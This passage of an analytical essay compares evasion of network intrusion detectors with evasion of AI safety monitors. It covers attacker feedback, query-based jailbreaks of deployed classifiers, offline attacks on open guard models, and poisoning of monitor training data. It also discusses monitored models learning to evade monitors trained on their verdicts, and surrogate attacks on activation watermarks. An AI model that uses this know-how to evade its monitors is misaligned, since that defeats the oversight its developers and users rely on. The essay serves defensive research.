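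A success rate of 21% per flow also isn't much use to an intruder who needs many flows to get through. If an attack takes ten flows and each has an independent 21% chance of evading the detector, the chance of raising no alarm is less than one in a million. Flows from one attack are probably not independent, so the real chance may be higher, but most such attacks would still raise at least one alarm.

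XGBoost was the hardest classifier to evade on average in every condition. Domico and colleagues attribute this to its abrupt decision boundaries, which give the attacking agent little to learn from. Part of its apparent robustness may therefore come from a weak attack, as it did when other researchers attacked XGBoost with ZOO.

The conditions that limit the attacker's knowledge may also give the attacker too much information. By default, the target detector labeled the surrogate's training data, and a real attacker could get those labels only by querying the detector. Domico and colleagues don't describe a different procedure for attackers without access to the model. They also measured success on altered flow records, so the results don't show that the disguised attacks would still work.

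I think the skeptics are mostly right about detectors that raise alerts silently, because attackers get no feedback and their success rate without it is low and unpredictable. The skeptics are less convincing about detectors that block traffic automatically, since the attacker can see whether each attempt was blocked.

### Two attackers of AI monitors

The same five powers apply to AI monitors, but a user has different ones from a monitored model. Some entries for the model are inferences from how developers train and monitor these systems.

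| Power | Outside user | Monitored model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's training data | Usually none | May have written some of it, if the monitor trains on its transcripts |
| Knowledge of what the monitor reads | Often available in published papers | May have learned it from the same papers during training |
| The trained monitor | Only if its weights are public | Usually none, unless the model assesses itself |
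| Feedback | Refusals, notices and bans | Usually none, unless its own training uses the monitor's verdicts |
| Changes to the input | Any text in the prompt | Its own reasoning, messages and commands |

An outside user of an AI model often gets clearer feedback than a network intruder. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, when a classifier flags certain requests, a less capable model answers instead. The user sees a notice, and a label identifies the model that answered. Developers who use Claude's API also learn which category of classifier blocked the request, according to Anthropic's billing guide.

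Anthropic at first hid one of these safeguards from users, who weren't told when Claude Fable 5 gave them less effective help with some work on developing advanced language models. After an outcry in June 2026, the company made the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". The company added that hidden safeguards can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms, but it concluded that users should know about them. Network operators rarely face this choice because they don't owe intruders an explanation.

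The feedback is imperfect because the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user may not know which part of the input caused the block. Probing can also be expensive. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before any output, and it considers how much it trusts the account. The attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) took about 660,000 queries to get past a deployed classifier and raised many flags, which would lead to bans on many systems.

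Users learn much less from monitors that run after the response. The self-assessment method of Zhang and colleagues runs after Claude has answered, so the user gets no immediate verdict. If the company later bans the account, the user may not know which conversation led to the ban.

Some attackers don't need the provider's feedback. Aremu and colleagues point out that the most widely used classifiers for checking a language model's text are open, so an attacker can run an exact copy on their own computer. The provider never sees the failed attempts, and an input that fools the copy also fools the original. Chrome's phishing detector had the same weakness, except that here the attacker also has the classifier's weights.

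Providers can respond by retraining, as network operators do. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic was targeting a known attack, unlike the daily retraining in the traffic experiment. The figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier resists others.

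### When the monitored model is the attacker

A monitored model may know how monitors work in general without buying accounts or sending probes, because it trained on text that describes them. It wouldn't learn the weights or alarm threshold of the monitor watching it from that text. Whether it also gets feedback depends on its developer. Gupta and Jenner (2025) warn in *RL-Obfuscation* that monitors may be used as training signals, and that such training can teach a model to evade them.

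Training a model on a monitor's verdicts differs from every attack on a traffic classifier described above, because the developer supplies the verdicts voluntarily and in large numbers. An intruder has to get each verdict from an unwilling defender and risks discovery each time. But the developer can also keep the verdicts out of training, whereas a network operator that blocks attacks can't stop the attacker from noticing the blocks.

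A monitor's training data is another possible weak point. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an intruder to influence a detector's training reliably, partly because the intruder can't tell which traffic the operator will use. A model may also be unable to predict which of its transcripts will be used to train a monitor. But those transcripts could make up a large share of the training data, while an intruder's traffic is normally a tiny fraction of a network's.

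When a model assesses its own behavior and is itself the threat, the attacker controls the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues exclude attackers with that much control because the defense has already failed in that case.

### A monitor with a secret key

Much of the argument that evasion is impractical depends on the attacker not knowing which features the detector uses. Activation watermarking instead assumes that the attacker knows the entire method except for a secret key, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. This assumption suits AI monitors because developers often publish how their monitors work.

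The key determines the secret direction, w, which is random. Fine-tuning pulls the model's activations towards w in harmful responses and away from it in harmless ones, while a penalty keeps the model's output close to what it was before. To check a response, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between w and the activations h at each token t:

cₜ = (hₜ · w) / (|hₜ| |w|)

This value is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The monitor averages these values over the response, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the response if the average exceeds a threshold.

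An ordinary activation probe is trained to find a direction that the model already uses to represent harm, so an attacker who trains another probe on the same model will probably find a similar one. By contrast, two random directions across 4,096 activations typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so a watermark made with one key should reveal little about a watermark made with another.

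Aremu and colleagues give their attacker the original model, the method, unlimited computing power and unlimited queries to the protected model. The attacker lacks the key and never sees the monitor's verdicts. In the main test, the attacker made a surrogate with a different key and used an automated search to find prompts that produced harmful responses without triggering the surrogate. The attacker then sent those prompts to the real system. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a false-positive rate of 1%, with and without the surrogate.

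| Monitor | Search without a surrogate monitor | Search with one |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| Activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

The surrogate helped the attacker against the ordinary probe, as expected. Against the watermark, the miss rate with a surrogate averaged 37% and ranged from 24% to 59% depending on the pair of keys. Aremu and colleagues emphasize this average, but it probably understates the risk, because a sensible attacker would skip the surrogate and use the ordinary search, which the watermark missed 68% of the time. If the attacker picks the better search for each monitor, the watermark's lead over the next-best monitor shrinks from 42 percentage points to 20. The comparison is rough because the two tests may not have used equivalent sets of responses.

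Using several surrogates didn't defeat the key either. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts produced harmful responses that got past four surrogates with different keys, and six of those 16 also got past a fifth. That rate is about the same as with one surrogate, though 16 prompts are too few to estimate it precisely. Aremu and colleagues suggest that some harmful responses activate the watermark only weakly, whatever the key.

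The method's fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on standard tests by up to 2.2 points, with the largest loss in coding. If a key leaked, the provider would have to fine-tune the model again. Fine-tuning took about four hours on one graphics card for a model with seven billion parameters, and would take far more computation for a leading commercial model.

The most important limit is that Aremu and colleagues exclude attackers who can query the monitor. If a provider used the watermark to block responses visibly, users could learn something about the secret direction from each block. The results therefore apply to a monitor that silently flags conversations for later review. They also don't cover the case where the monitored model is the attacker. The watermark is in that model's own activations, and training the model on the monitor's outputs would amount to querying the monitor a very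 large number of times.

### Which threat models carry over

NetMasquerade's attacker is the closest match for a chatbot user whose requests get visibly blocked. Both change the real input and learn only whether it passed. The user risks bans and charges, while an administrator may notice the attacker's probes.

A user facing a silent monitor is more like the attacker in the Domico study who knows neither the model nor the network. A monitored model is in a similar position if its developer keeps the monitor's verdicts out of its training. But the 21% success rate doesn't show how often the user or the model would succeed, because it comes from adding bytes, packets and delay to flow records.

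Zaro's attackers have the detector's exact scores or its weights. Most users of a hosted AI system have neither, because a user can get them only when the monitor is an open model that they can run themselves. The developer has both, so these attacks are still useful for internal testing.

The attacker in Raj and colleagues' experiment can edit any feature directly. Users of an AI model can't, because they can choose any text but can't directly set the activations it produces. None of the traffic experiments discussed here covers a model trained on its monitor's verdicts. The closest equivalent would be an experiment in which the intrusion detector's operator also trained the intruder.
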